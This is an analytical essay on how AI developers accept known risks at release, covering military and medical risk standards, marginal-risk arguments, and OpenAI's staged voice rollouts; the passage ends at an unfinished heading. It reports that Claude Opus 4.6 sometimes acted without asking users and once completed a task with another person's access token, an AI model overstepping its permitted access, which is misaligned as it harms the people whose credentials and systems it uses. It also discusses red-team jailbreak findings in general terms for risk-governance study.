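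The witnesses' accounts warrant some caution because Toner and McCauley were on the losing side of the dispute, and they and Murati gave evidence in a case brought by Musk, who runs a competitor. In May 2026 the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had improperly abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't establish what Altman told the directors about safety reviews.

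### What became of the DSB

A month after the dismissal, OpenAI promised that its new Safety Advisory Group would send reports to leadership and the board of directors "concurrently", in an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the company stopped sending the board these reports automatically in 2025, although the board's safety committee supposedly has the power to halt a release.

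These arrangements mostly concern OpenAI's own decisions, but Microsoft ran the test in India, using a model whose weights it already held. OpenAI's directors would learn of a similar test today only if Microsoft, or OpenAI staff who knew what Microsoft was doing, told them. A joint panel required to report to the directors could tell them, but it isn't clear that such a panel still exists.

In October 2023, OpenAI said that the DSB's role might evolve. Since then, neither company seems to have announced whether the DSB has closed or still meets. Each company now has its own published procedure for approving releases, and Microsoft revised its procedure in February 2026. These separate procedures may have replaced the joint review, or the companies may have continued it privately.

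## Accepting known risk at release

Directors who learn of a fault before launch may still decide to ship the product. Few complex products are free of known faults, and a company that waited to fix them all might never release anything. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorised person to go ahead despite the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

Accepting a risk, unlike fixing a fault, leaves the product as it is and makes someone answerable for the consequences. If people silently tolerate a fault, the product also stays the same, but nobody has decided anything. This seems to have happened with the complaints about Microsoft's chatbot in India, which the executive in charge of Bing hadn't seen. Waiving a rule removes an obstacle to release, as when Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch constraint on the shuttle's O-rings for six flights. A waiver amounts to risk acceptance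 only if someone also estimates the danger and takes responsibility for it. A company can also accept a risk without a waiver if no rule covers it.

### What the record should contain

A good record lets somebody who wasn't at the meeting check the decision later. For the invented voice assistant that sometimes imitated its callers, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant speaks in the caller's own voice, mostly after an interruption over background noise |
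| Likelihood | 2 in 30,000 test calls with the filter on, or about 3 a day at 50,000 calls (95% confidence interval: 0.4 to 12 a day) |
| Severity | Distress for the caller, and possible fraud if someone learns to trigger it |
| Safeguards | Voice filter, English only, 5% of users |
| Signed by | The executive in charge, with the reviewer's written objection attached |
| Expires | After 60 days, or when the company retrains the model |
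| Reopened by | More than ten confirmed imitations in a day, a successful deliberate attack, or a plan to add a language |

The record should include the confidence interval because it shows how weak the evidence is. The estimate of three imitations a day is well below the limit of ten, but the test results are also consistent with 12, so the executive should know that the company may have to switch the assistant off.

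The expiry date guards against the gradual acceptance that Vaughan described at NASA, since somebody has to re-examine the evidence and sign again. An Air Force rule for one of its test centres, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, has this effect by requiring staff to review high risks every year and whenever they modify the system. For a modification, they must also reassess the risk and get it accepted again.

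### Who signs under MIL-STD-882E

The US military requires a more senior person to sign off on a larger risk. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out this method for hardware and software. An amended edition, listed as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is now current, but the tables described here come from the 2012 text.

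Staff first identify a hazard and the accident it could lead to. They rate the accident's severity and probability, then look up the risk level in a matrix. The probability bands below are examples from the standard, and a programme can define others.

| Probability over a stated exposure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
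| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do serious and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. Critical accidents include those that could hospitalize three or more people or cost between $1 million and $10 million.

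Staff then try to reduce the risk, ideally by choosing a design that removes the hazard. Failing that, they alter the design, add a protective device, add a warning system or, as the weakest option, rely on signs, procedures and training. They should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. A chatbot's usage policy is roughly equivalent to a sign, so by this standard it would be poor protection against deadly misuse.

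The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), requires an official to accept the remaining risk before a system exposes anyone to it. The programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the level of the programme executive officer, who is more senior. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who runs acquisition for a whole branch of the department, such as the Army.

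For serious and high risks, a representative of the people exposed must also formally agree, and must be of equivalent rank to the official who accepts the risk. None of the AI frameworks described earlier gives users or the public a comparable right to refuse.

The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The matrix therefore determines who decides whether to accept a risk, but no cell in it blocks release, so it isn't a substitute for a stop-ship criterion.

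### A jailbreak in the matrix

Suppose a red team finds a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's refusals, that leads the model to give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. Engineers improve the filter, but the red team still occasionally gets through. The accident to rate is a deadly attack that would not have succeeded without the model, and the exposure is one year of general release.

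The numbers in this example are invented. Ten people a year seriously try to use the model in this way, and each has a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak that works. Someone who finds one has a 0.5% chance of carrying out a deadly attack that would otherwise have failed. The estimated risk of such an attack over the year is 10 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.005, or 5 in 1,000. An attack could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic.

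| Estimated chance in a year | Probability band | Risk level | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive |
| 5 in 10,000 | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer level |
| 5 in 100,000 | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer level |
| 5 in 10 million | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |

If the chance that a jailbreak leads to a successful attack is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the total falls tenfold and a less senior official can sign. In an AI company with a similar scheme, the head of safety might then sign instead of the chief executive. A red team can learn something about how often people find jailbreaks, but it can't run a trial to see how many of those people go on to kill someone. Two experts could easily differ by a factor of ten on that number, which in this example is enough to change who signs.

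When higher risk estimates require a more senior signer, a manager who wants to keep control of a decision has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. One remedy would be to choose the signer based on the top of the plausible range. If experts put the risk between 5 in 10,000 and 5 in 1,000, the higher figure would apply and the decision would go to the most senior official.

The unit of exposure can matter even more than the estimate. If a fault leads to a death in one of every 100 million conversations, it is improbable per conversation, so the risk is medium and the programme manager can accept it. But at a million conversations a day, the company should expect between three and four deaths a year, and the chance of at least one is about 97%. Measured over a year of service, the same fault is frequent and the risk is high. MIL-STD-882E requires programmes to document their numerical definitions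 of probability, which at least makes the choice of unit visible.

An AI company would also have to extend the severity scale, because a single death and a pandemic both count as catastrophic. Programmes can adapt the matrix if they get formal approval. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses much higher cut-offs, and the risks it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

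The matrix has a more basic problem when applied to AI. The Department of Defense warns that programmes can't assess software on severity and probability alone, because past data don't show how likely a particular software function is to fail. They must also consider how much control the software has, which ranges from acting on its own with no chance for anyone to intervene to having no effect on safety. The more control it has and the worse the possible accident, the more analysis and testing the programme must do.

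A programme that skips the required work on the most critical software has to record the risk as high. It can then either pay for the work or ask for the high risk to be accepted. This is a good rule for AI because leaving a system unexamined can't lower its risk rating. It would also be demanding, because the required work includes analysing the design and the code, and engineers can't read a language model's billions of learned numbers as they would read code. A strict assessor might therefore rate any AI agent that controls dangerous equipment as high risk, however well it did in tests.

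### Weighing risk against benefit in ISO 14971

A surgeon may reasonably use a device that sometimes harms patients if it saves many more. *Medical devices* (2019), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 14971, is built around this kind of comparison. It covers medical software as well as physical devices. Manufacturers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't specify the level.

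Medical device manufacturers judge individual risks first, then the overall residual risk. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, they can use one set of criteria for individual risks, to help decide where they need more protection, and another for overall risk, to help decide whether they can sell the device. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains that, in the second judgement, manufacturers must weigh all the remaining risks together against the benefits of the device's intended use.

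The second judgement is necessary because small risks add up. If a medical device has 40 independent faults and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of injuring a patient, the manufacturer might find each one acceptable, but together they would injure about 2% of patients. A developer that reviews an AI model's red-team findings one at a time could overlook their combined risk in the same way.

ISO 14971 defines benefit as a positive effect on someone's health, on how clinicians manage patients, or on public health, so the manufacturer's profit doesn't count. The person who bears the risk of a medical device is often the person it is meant to help. The manufacturer must disclose the remaining risks, and a doctor who knows the patient can then decide separately whether to use the device.

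General-purpose AI fits this model less well. If a chatbot saves millions of office workers an hour a week but helps one person build a weapon, the victims may never have used it. Most users also get the product directly, without anyone in the doctor's position. ISO notes that people judge a risk differently when exposure is involuntary or affects a vulnerable group. Both conditions are plausible reasons to object to simply adding up benefits and harms, which would let enough convenience for users outweigh a few deaths among other people.

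### Written justifications and safety margins for AI

AI developers have adopted parts of both approaches. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate accepts any residual risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, 2026, also requires staff to document why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding.

These conditions are the most useful part of the record. For example, a company might justify a release because a filter stops nearly all dangerous requests and only a few thousand vetted customers have access. If it later opens the model to everyone, the second reason no longer holds, and a reader can see this without redoing any tests. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises a new assessment if it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for acceptance has been seriously undermined, for example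 by further training, riskier uses of the model or serious incidents. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

OpenAI doesn't promise to publish its justification for accepting a risk, although it reports details of its assessments in system cards. Its framework also doesn't set a date on which the acceptance expires. A scheduled review is weaker than an expiry date because the model stays on sale if staff postpone the review.

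Anthropic compares risks and benefits in its Risk Reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires staff to use the reports to reconsider whether some earlier decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. Anthropic counts more as a benefit than a medical manufacturer could. For instance, when it relies partly on comparisons with competitors, it can include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Those benefits may be real, but the company is judging its own influence and has an obvious reason to rate it highly.

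The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows companies that sign it to proceed with a model only if they determine that the model's risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as restricting, withholding or recalling the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that following the Code is optional, but companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

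Companies set their own acceptance criteria under the Code, much as manufacturers do under ISO 14971. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

The Code then requires a safety margin to allow for ways the assessment could be wrong. The model might improve after the tests, the testers might have failed to bring out its full abilities, or attackers might get round the safeguards. Suppose a company will accept a jailbreak that works at most once in 1,000 attempts. If the red team made 3,000 attempts and all of them failed, that would just about support the limit at 95% confidence, with no margin. If the company thinks real attackers could be three times as successful as its testers, it should aim for one in 3,000 instead,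 which would take about 9,000 attempts, all failed, to support.

OpenAI says it includes appropriate margins but doesn't give their size. It also describes its tier for harmful manipulation as exploratory and doesn't define levels for it. That is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers, since manipulation is one of the risks the Code specifically lists. However, the public framework is a summary, and the unpublished version may contain more.

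### The marginal-risk argument

A developer may find that its model is dangerous in absolute terms and still argue for releasing it, because a similar danger already exists. Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. A competitor has already released a model with the same dangerous capability.
2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker.
3. People who want to do harm can use the competitor's model instead.
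4. Strict safeguards on the developer's own model would therefore prevent little harm.
5. Those safeguards have costs, such as refusing legitimate researchers.
6. A developer should judge a release by the risk it adds and not by the total risk in the world.

It follows that the developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than the danger would otherwise call for.

In some cases this is plainly right. If anyone can download a model, securing a less capable one protects nobody. The EU accepts this reasoning in one part of its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, which exempts a model from the security requirements if people can freely download a more capable one.

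The argument is weaker when both models are commercial products with safeguards. A developer can test a competitor's model to check the first premise, but much of what protects that model, such as monitoring and account bans, is hard to see from outside. The fourth premise also may not follow from the third, even if attackers are free to switch models. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of jailbreaking each model, access to both rather than one raises the chance of success from 10% to 19%. The second release nearly doubles the risk even though the two models are equally dangerous.

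The main objection to the sixth premise is that each developer can cite the others, which leaves no one accountable for the total risk. If two companies sell equally dangerous models that an attacker could use equally well, each can truthfully say that it adds almost no risk, because the attacker would use the other model if one were withdrawn. But together the companies are responsible for all of the risk, which would disappear if both withdrew their models.

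The baseline can also rise over time. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 10% to the existing risk. Each could call its contribution small, but the final risk would be about 2.6 times the original (1.1 to the power of 10).

OpenAI allows for the argument in its Preparedness Framework, but with conditions. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It can then lower its own requirements in that area only if all of these hold:

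- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition partly answers the objection. Two companies that followed it could not keep undercutting each other, because only the company with the stronger safeguards would be allowed to relax them, and it would have to stop before reaching the other's level. But a third company that ignored the rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards towards its own level. Public acknowledgement helps because outsiders could then dispute the claims about the competitor.

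OpenAI also considers marginal risk when its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models, and OpenAI does not attach any of the three conditions to that assessment. The group could therefore find moderate safeguards sufficient partly because competitors' safeguards are poor, and OpenAI might not consider this an adjustment it has to announce.

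Developers can stop the baseline from rising by fixing it in the past. In defining High biological capability, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Each release is then compared with the same baseline, so a developer can't call a model harmless just because last year's models were nearly as dangerous. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution to them is small.

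### When danger can't be ruled out

All of these methods need an estimate of what the model can do, and sometimes the tests are inconclusive. In that case, a precautionary rating treats the model as dangerous until someone shows that it isn't.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company hadn't established that the model could do this, but it had been able to rule it out for earlier models. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the ordinary safeguards.

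The ASL-3 protections include filters trained to block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and tighter security for the model's weights. On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. That argument is reasonable, but relaxing a stop-ship criterion just before having to meet it makes the criterion less credible.

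OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

The argument for precaution is that wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe would do much more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. If it would do 1,000 times as much harm, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.1%. A company that waits until it is nearly certain of the danger might not act until after an attack.

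Unnecessary safeguards still do harm, since filters for biological weapons can also block vaccine researchers. "Unable to rule out" is also a vague standard. Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so staff have to decide how much doubt is enough, and neither company has published a probability. A team under pressure could decide that a worrying test result leaves too little doubt about safety to matter.

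A precautionary rating can also make a release easier. With its safeguards ready, Anthropic could launch Claude Opus 4 without first settling what the model could do. This seems a good tradeoff if the safeguards work, but if they fail, the company has released a model whose danger it never fully measured. The red team's tests of the safeguards therefore matter more.

### A failure disclosed at launch

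Developers also accept failures they have observed directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking the user first when working as an agent. In one case it completed a task using an access token it had found and identified as someone else's. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 showed more of this overly independent behaviour than earlier models when operating a computer. It released the model after concluding that none of the problems was serious enough to change its assessment of whether to deploy it.

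Whether that was reasonable depends partly on decisions Anthropic didn't make. An agent that borrows a colleague's token on a test machine may cause only embarrassment, but one with access to a hospital's records or a bank's payment system could do serious damage. Under MIL-STD-882E, these would be different configurations, each needing its own assessment. Anthropic can't assess every customer's configuration, so it has to rely partly on telling customers about the remaining risks, as medical device manufacturers do with doctors.

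A customer who reads the system card can require human approval for sensitive actions or deny the agent access to other people's credentials. To decide how much protection to pay for, the customer also needs to know how often the behaviour occurs in a setup like its own, which it would probably have to test itself. A company that connects the agent to its systems without such testing is silently tolerating the risk, even though Anthropic has disclosed it.

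## Delays and staged rollouts of voice features

Anthropic dealt with the known faults in Claude Opus 4.6 partly by telling customers about them. A company can also use a finding to change when a product launches, who gets it first or what it can do. OpenAI made such changes to its voice products between 2024 and 2026, although it is often hard to tell how much the red team influenced them.

### What speech adds to the risks

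A voice model can give dangerous instructions, like a text chatbot, and it can also imitate real people. Voice Engine, an OpenAI model that turns text into speech, can copy a voice from a 15-second recording. Shortly before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, according to Fortune (2024).

A voice model also takes in users' speech, so it might identify a stranger from a recording, which would be useful for surveillance, or guess a speaker's personal traits. OpenAI separates guesses that the audio can't support, such as how intelligent or religious a speaker is, from those it might support, such as where an accent comes from. Even a correct guess can do harm if someone uses it to track people or treat them differently.

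People may also become attached to a model that sounds human. In early tests of GPT-4o, which takes in and produces speech directly, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together."

Speech is harder to filter than writing. A company can check a written answer before the user sees any of it, but GPT-4o replies to speech in about a third of a second on average, and holding back each reply for a full check would make the conversation too slow. OpenAI therefore checks the voice while the model is talking, so a user may hear the start of a bad answer before the filter cuts it off.

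### From the demonstration to the wider release

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's new voice feature on May 13, 2024 and promised to release it in the "coming weeks". In the demonstration, the assistant sang, calmed a nervous speaker and read stories dramatically (Axios, 2024). OpenAI released the model for text that month, after hurried testing, but held back the voice feature.

OpenAI planned to give an early trial (alpha) of its voice assistant to a small group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers in late June. On June 25 it announced that it needed another month to "reach our bar to launch", according to The Star's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant to address safety issues*. It expected all Plus subscribers to have the feature in the autumn.

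Within days, OpenAI accidentally gave a few people access anyway. *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (Willison, 2024) links to one user's recording of the assistant telling a spooky story with its own thunder effects.

The alpha began on July 30 with four preset voices, and OpenAI invited more subscribers over the following weeks. It was still running on September 14, when the company posted the outage notice *Advanced Voice inaccessible to some alpha users* (2024). OpenAI released the feature more widely that autumn.

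### What the testers found

More than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. Between them they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. OpenAI organised the work in four phases:

1. Ten testers tried early versions of the model, one exchange at a time.
2. Thirty testers attacked versions with early safeguards and could hold longer conversations.
3. Sixty-five testers worked on later versions, including candidates for release, with improved safeguards.
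4. Sixty-five testers talked to near-final models in real time through the iPhone app, as customers would.

Testing in phases let OpenAI make repairs between phases and test the finished product as well as the model. But the last phase ended in late June, when the company had planned to start the alpha, so the original timetable left very little time to fix anything testers found in the app.

OpenAI used the testers' results to design several measurements, and it compared an early version of the model with the one it released.

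| Finding | Main safeguard | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| The model speaks in an unapproved voice, sometimes the user's own | Training on preset voices, and a filter that stops the conversation | The filter caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" |
| It identifies people by their voices | Training to refuse | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% |
| It guesses personal traits | Training to refuse baseless guesses and hedge the others | Correct responses rose from 60% to 84% |
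| It gives forbidden content in speech | Refusal training carried over from text, and a filter on transcripts | 93% of responses to spoken prompts were not unsafe, against 95% for text |

The fix for personal traits was the least complete, since the released model still responded wrongly about one time in six. OpenAI also blocked erotic and violent speech, which it thought could be more harmful spoken than written. It built filters to block music and told the model not to sing, so alpha subscribers didn't get the singing that OpenAI had demonstrated on stage in May.

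Like the invented voice assistant described earlier, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI trained it to use voices recorded with actors, then added the same kind of filter as in that example. The company tested the filter on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, on the model's other preset voices and on a range of human voices.

OpenAI acknowledged that the model still had the fault but called the remaining risk minimal because of the filter. This is plausible, but the company doesn't report how many clips it tested the filter on. A filter that misses 1% of imitations could still get a perfect score on 300 independent clips.

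The filter's false-alarm rate is harder to judge, because precision depends on how common wrong voices are in the test. Its precision in English was 96%, meaning that 96 of every 100 conversations it flagged contained a wrong voice. If half the test conversations contained one, the filter wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal ones. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, it would cut off about 42 good conversations for each bad one. OpenAI's test may well have included a larger share of normal speech, which would make the true false-alarm rate lower. The company admitted that it was disconnecting more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

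The table's other scores may overstate how well the model's safeguards work in noisy places. OpenAI produced much of its test speech by running written prompts through Voice Engine, and it warned that such recordings might not capture background noise or people talking over one another. Its red team saw signs that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards. OpenAI listed this among the problems for which its safeguards were undeveloped or still in progress.

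OpenAI also had no specific safeguard for emotional attachment. It said the examples it had seen were benign and promised more study. More than 14 months later, it published a benchmark for emotional reliance in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

### Whether red-teaming caused the delay

When OpenAI delayed its voice feature in June 2024, it said it was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", working on the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people without slowing down. Red-teaming could easily have exposed the problem with refusals, but the other two reasons would have been enough to delay many products that had no safety problem.

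OpenAI announced the delay as the final phase of testing was ending, which suggests that the red team played a role. Infrastructure explains less than it first seems to, because the postponed trial was for a small group and didn't need enough servers for millions of users. OpenAI may still have wanted to be able to expand quickly once the trial began.

On the other hand, OpenAI had already chosen its main protection against voice imitation. On June 7, its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) announced that GPT-4o would use only preset voices. The original date may also have been unrealistic. TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* (2024) notes that the May demonstration came a day before Google's developer conference and gives some credence to the theory that OpenAI showed the feature prematurely. OpenAI had also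 demonstrated video and screen sharing, which weren't ready for the alpha either.

OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks doesn't seem to have required a delay. The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o as borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other areas, and the rules at the time allowed OpenAI to release a medium-risk model. The medium rating came from the model's writing. In a study of more than 3,800 people, voice conversations with the model shifted opinions only 65% as much as conversations with a human did, and the effect had almost disappeared a week later.

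The most useful record for identifying the cause of the delay would be a list of the launch requirements that OpenAI hadn't met on June 25, 2024, with the date it met each one. The safety work determined the length of the delay if the servers were ready in early July but the model kept failing its refusal tests until the end of the month, but not if the model passed in June and the servers weren't ready until late July. The dates of the red team's findings would also show whether testers discovered the refusal problem or OpenAI already knew about it.

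The published scores don't show whether red-teaming delayed the feature, because OpenAI doesn't date the "early" version of GPT-4o. The model might have reached 98% on refusing to identify speakers in May or in late July. Red-teaming probably contributed to the delay, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that the feature would otherwise have launched on time. There is better evidence that red-teaming affected the product's design, since OpenAI describes testing safeguards with the red team and using the results to improve them.

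### Voice Engine

OpenAI mainly restricted who could use Voice Engine. It developed the model in late 2022 and used it in ChatGPT from September 2023, but only with voices based on recordings by professional actors. Letting customers copy a voice they chose was much riskier.

OpenAI had planned to offer this ability to as many as 100 developers. After hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives, the company shared it with about 10 instead, The Japan Times (2024) reported. The public explanation for the smaller release is therefore outside advice, with no mention of a red-team finding.

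The chosen partners had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They couldn't let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it.

In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI said any broad release should have a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go" list that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI kept its preview small, although it could have argued that its product would add little risk because several startups already sold voice cloning.

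More than a year after OpenAI announced Voice Engine, BGR noted that the company still hadn't released it. OpenAI did gradually offer some businesses a similar service called Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access in December 2025, though still only for eligible customers. By October 2026, a customer who wanted to copy a voice needed OpenAI's approval, a recording of the speaker reading a set consent statement, and a voice sample from the same person.

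The consent recording largely provides the first protection that OpenAI proposed in 2024, but OpenAI's guide for developers doesn't mention a no-go list. Such a list would be most useful for a newer feature that lets any customer of the company's programming interface (API) create a voice from a written description, with no recording or consent. The rules forbid asking for a named person, but a customer could describe a celebrity's voice without giving the name, and a no-go list might catch the resemblance.

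### GPT-Live

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (July 8, 2026) announced voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. By then, OpenAI had learned from two years of Advanced Voice Mode, which was built on GPT-4o.

In the first of three red-teaming rounds, GPT-Live followed OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation even before safety training, so the company could concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI then compared the full-size model, GPT-Live-1, with Advanced Voice Mode on difficult prompts, some of them recordings that users had agreed to share and others synthetic. Higher scores indicate safer responses.

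| Risk | User recordings, old model | User recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, old model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The new model did better on everything except emotional reliance in real recordings. OpenAI calls that decline slight and not statistically significant. But OpenAI built the test around cases that the old model didn't handle ideally, so a new model that was equally safe overall would probably have scored higher than the old one, because its mistakes would tend to be on other cases.

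Real conversations also tend to be longer and more ambiguous than synthetic ones, and OpenAI warns that success on synthetic prompts may not carry over to them. The company still concluded that its later rounds of red-teaming had shown the new safeguards to be robust, which looks too confident in the case of emotional reliance.

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither the full-size GPT-Live model nor its smaller version could plausibly reach the High threshold on its own in any of the framework's three areas. For cybersecurity, OpenAI noted that the models couldn't run code and had few tools. The models passed harder tasks to GPT-5.5, which had its own safeguards. OpenAI didn't test for AI self-improvement because GPT-Live was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI promised to reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before giving GPT-Live more tools.

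Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI brought the new voice to its desktop app, where people could use it to have the AI complete tasks, according to *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026). On July 31, OpenAI added watermarks to the audio, a protection that Voice Engine's partners had worked with since the preview began.

In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced that outside developers could use the model and pair it with another company's model for harder work. This changed one of the facts behind the July assessment, because another company's model doesn't come with OpenAI's safeguards. That seems a good reason for a new review, but the announcement doesn't mention one.

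### When a staged rollout reduces risk

A staged rollout can protect people if the company learns from the first stage and is willing to act on it. The company should decide beforehand what to measure and which results would lead it to expand, pause or withdraw the feature. The first group should resemble later users, and the stage should last long enough for harm to appear. Someone also needs the authority and the technical means to reverse the rollout. Without these conditions, a gradual release may reduce the load on the company's servers, but it exposes later users to the same risk a few weeks after the first group.

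The GPT-4o alpha met some of these conditions. OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, so it could switch the feature off. It also said the timetable depended on meeting a "high safety and reliability bar". But it had already announced that all Plus subscribers should expect access in the autumn, and it didn't publish the results that would justify expansion. VentureBeat couldn't establish how the company was choosing the first users. A trial of a few weeks was also too short to show whether people would come to depend on the assistant over many months.

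Voice Engine had clearer conditions for expansion, since an outsider can check whether a product asks for the speaker's consent. Clear conditions also mattered more for Voice Engine, because even a small first stage of voice cloning is only partly reversible. OpenAI can close a customer's account, but it can't recall a fake recording that is already circulating.

OpenAI could reverse GPT-Live's launch because it kept its older voice modes available. Some people had early access, including Willison, who had used it for a few weeks (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). OpenAI then began releasing it worldwide as the default voice. The company planned to monitor emotional reliance after launch but didn't say what result would make it withdraw the model.

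OpenAI could have investigated the doubtful score on emotional reliance with a randomized trial. More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week by voice or dictation, so giving GPT-Live to a random 1% of them would have included about 1.5 million people. Suppose one in 1,000 normally shows signs of emotional reliance. OpenAI would then expect about 1,500 cases in the trial group, with a 95% range of about 76 either way. It could clearly detect a 10% increase, or 150 more cases, by comparing the group with people still using the old voice. OpenAI could have decided in advance not to expand the trial beyond 1% if it found such an increase.

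OpenAI already takes measurements that could support a rule like this. For GPT-5.1, it used early data from live use to look for changes in how the model handled emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. It continued measuring after launch to help decide whether to add more safeguards.

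## Models withheld, paused or cancelled

OpenAI changed the timing and design of its voice features, and most of them reached customers in the end. Developers have sometimes taken stronger steps with a whole model:

- Withholding. The company finishes a model but doesn't offer it to the public. It may still use the model itself, so the risks of internal use remain.
- Pausing training. The company stops making a model more capable for a while. Models already on sale stay on sale.
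- Restricting access. Only some customers get the model, or everyone gets it with certain abilities blocked.
- Cancelling a release. The company decides that a particular version will never go on sale, though a later version may share most of its training.

A company can combine these steps, and news reports don't always separate them. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) described this as a delay in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while Zeff (2026) wrote the same day in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI was scrapping the release. After a delay, the public gets the model that failed its tests, presumably repaired, whereas after a cancellation it gets a different model, which someone has to check for the old fault.

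### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version, withholding the full one because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. No written rule required OpenAI to withhold it. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when the company reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

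Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Others had trained a similar model by August, so withholding the original protected people less as the year went on. Each stage of the release was also irreversible, because anyone could copy the weights once OpenAI published them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

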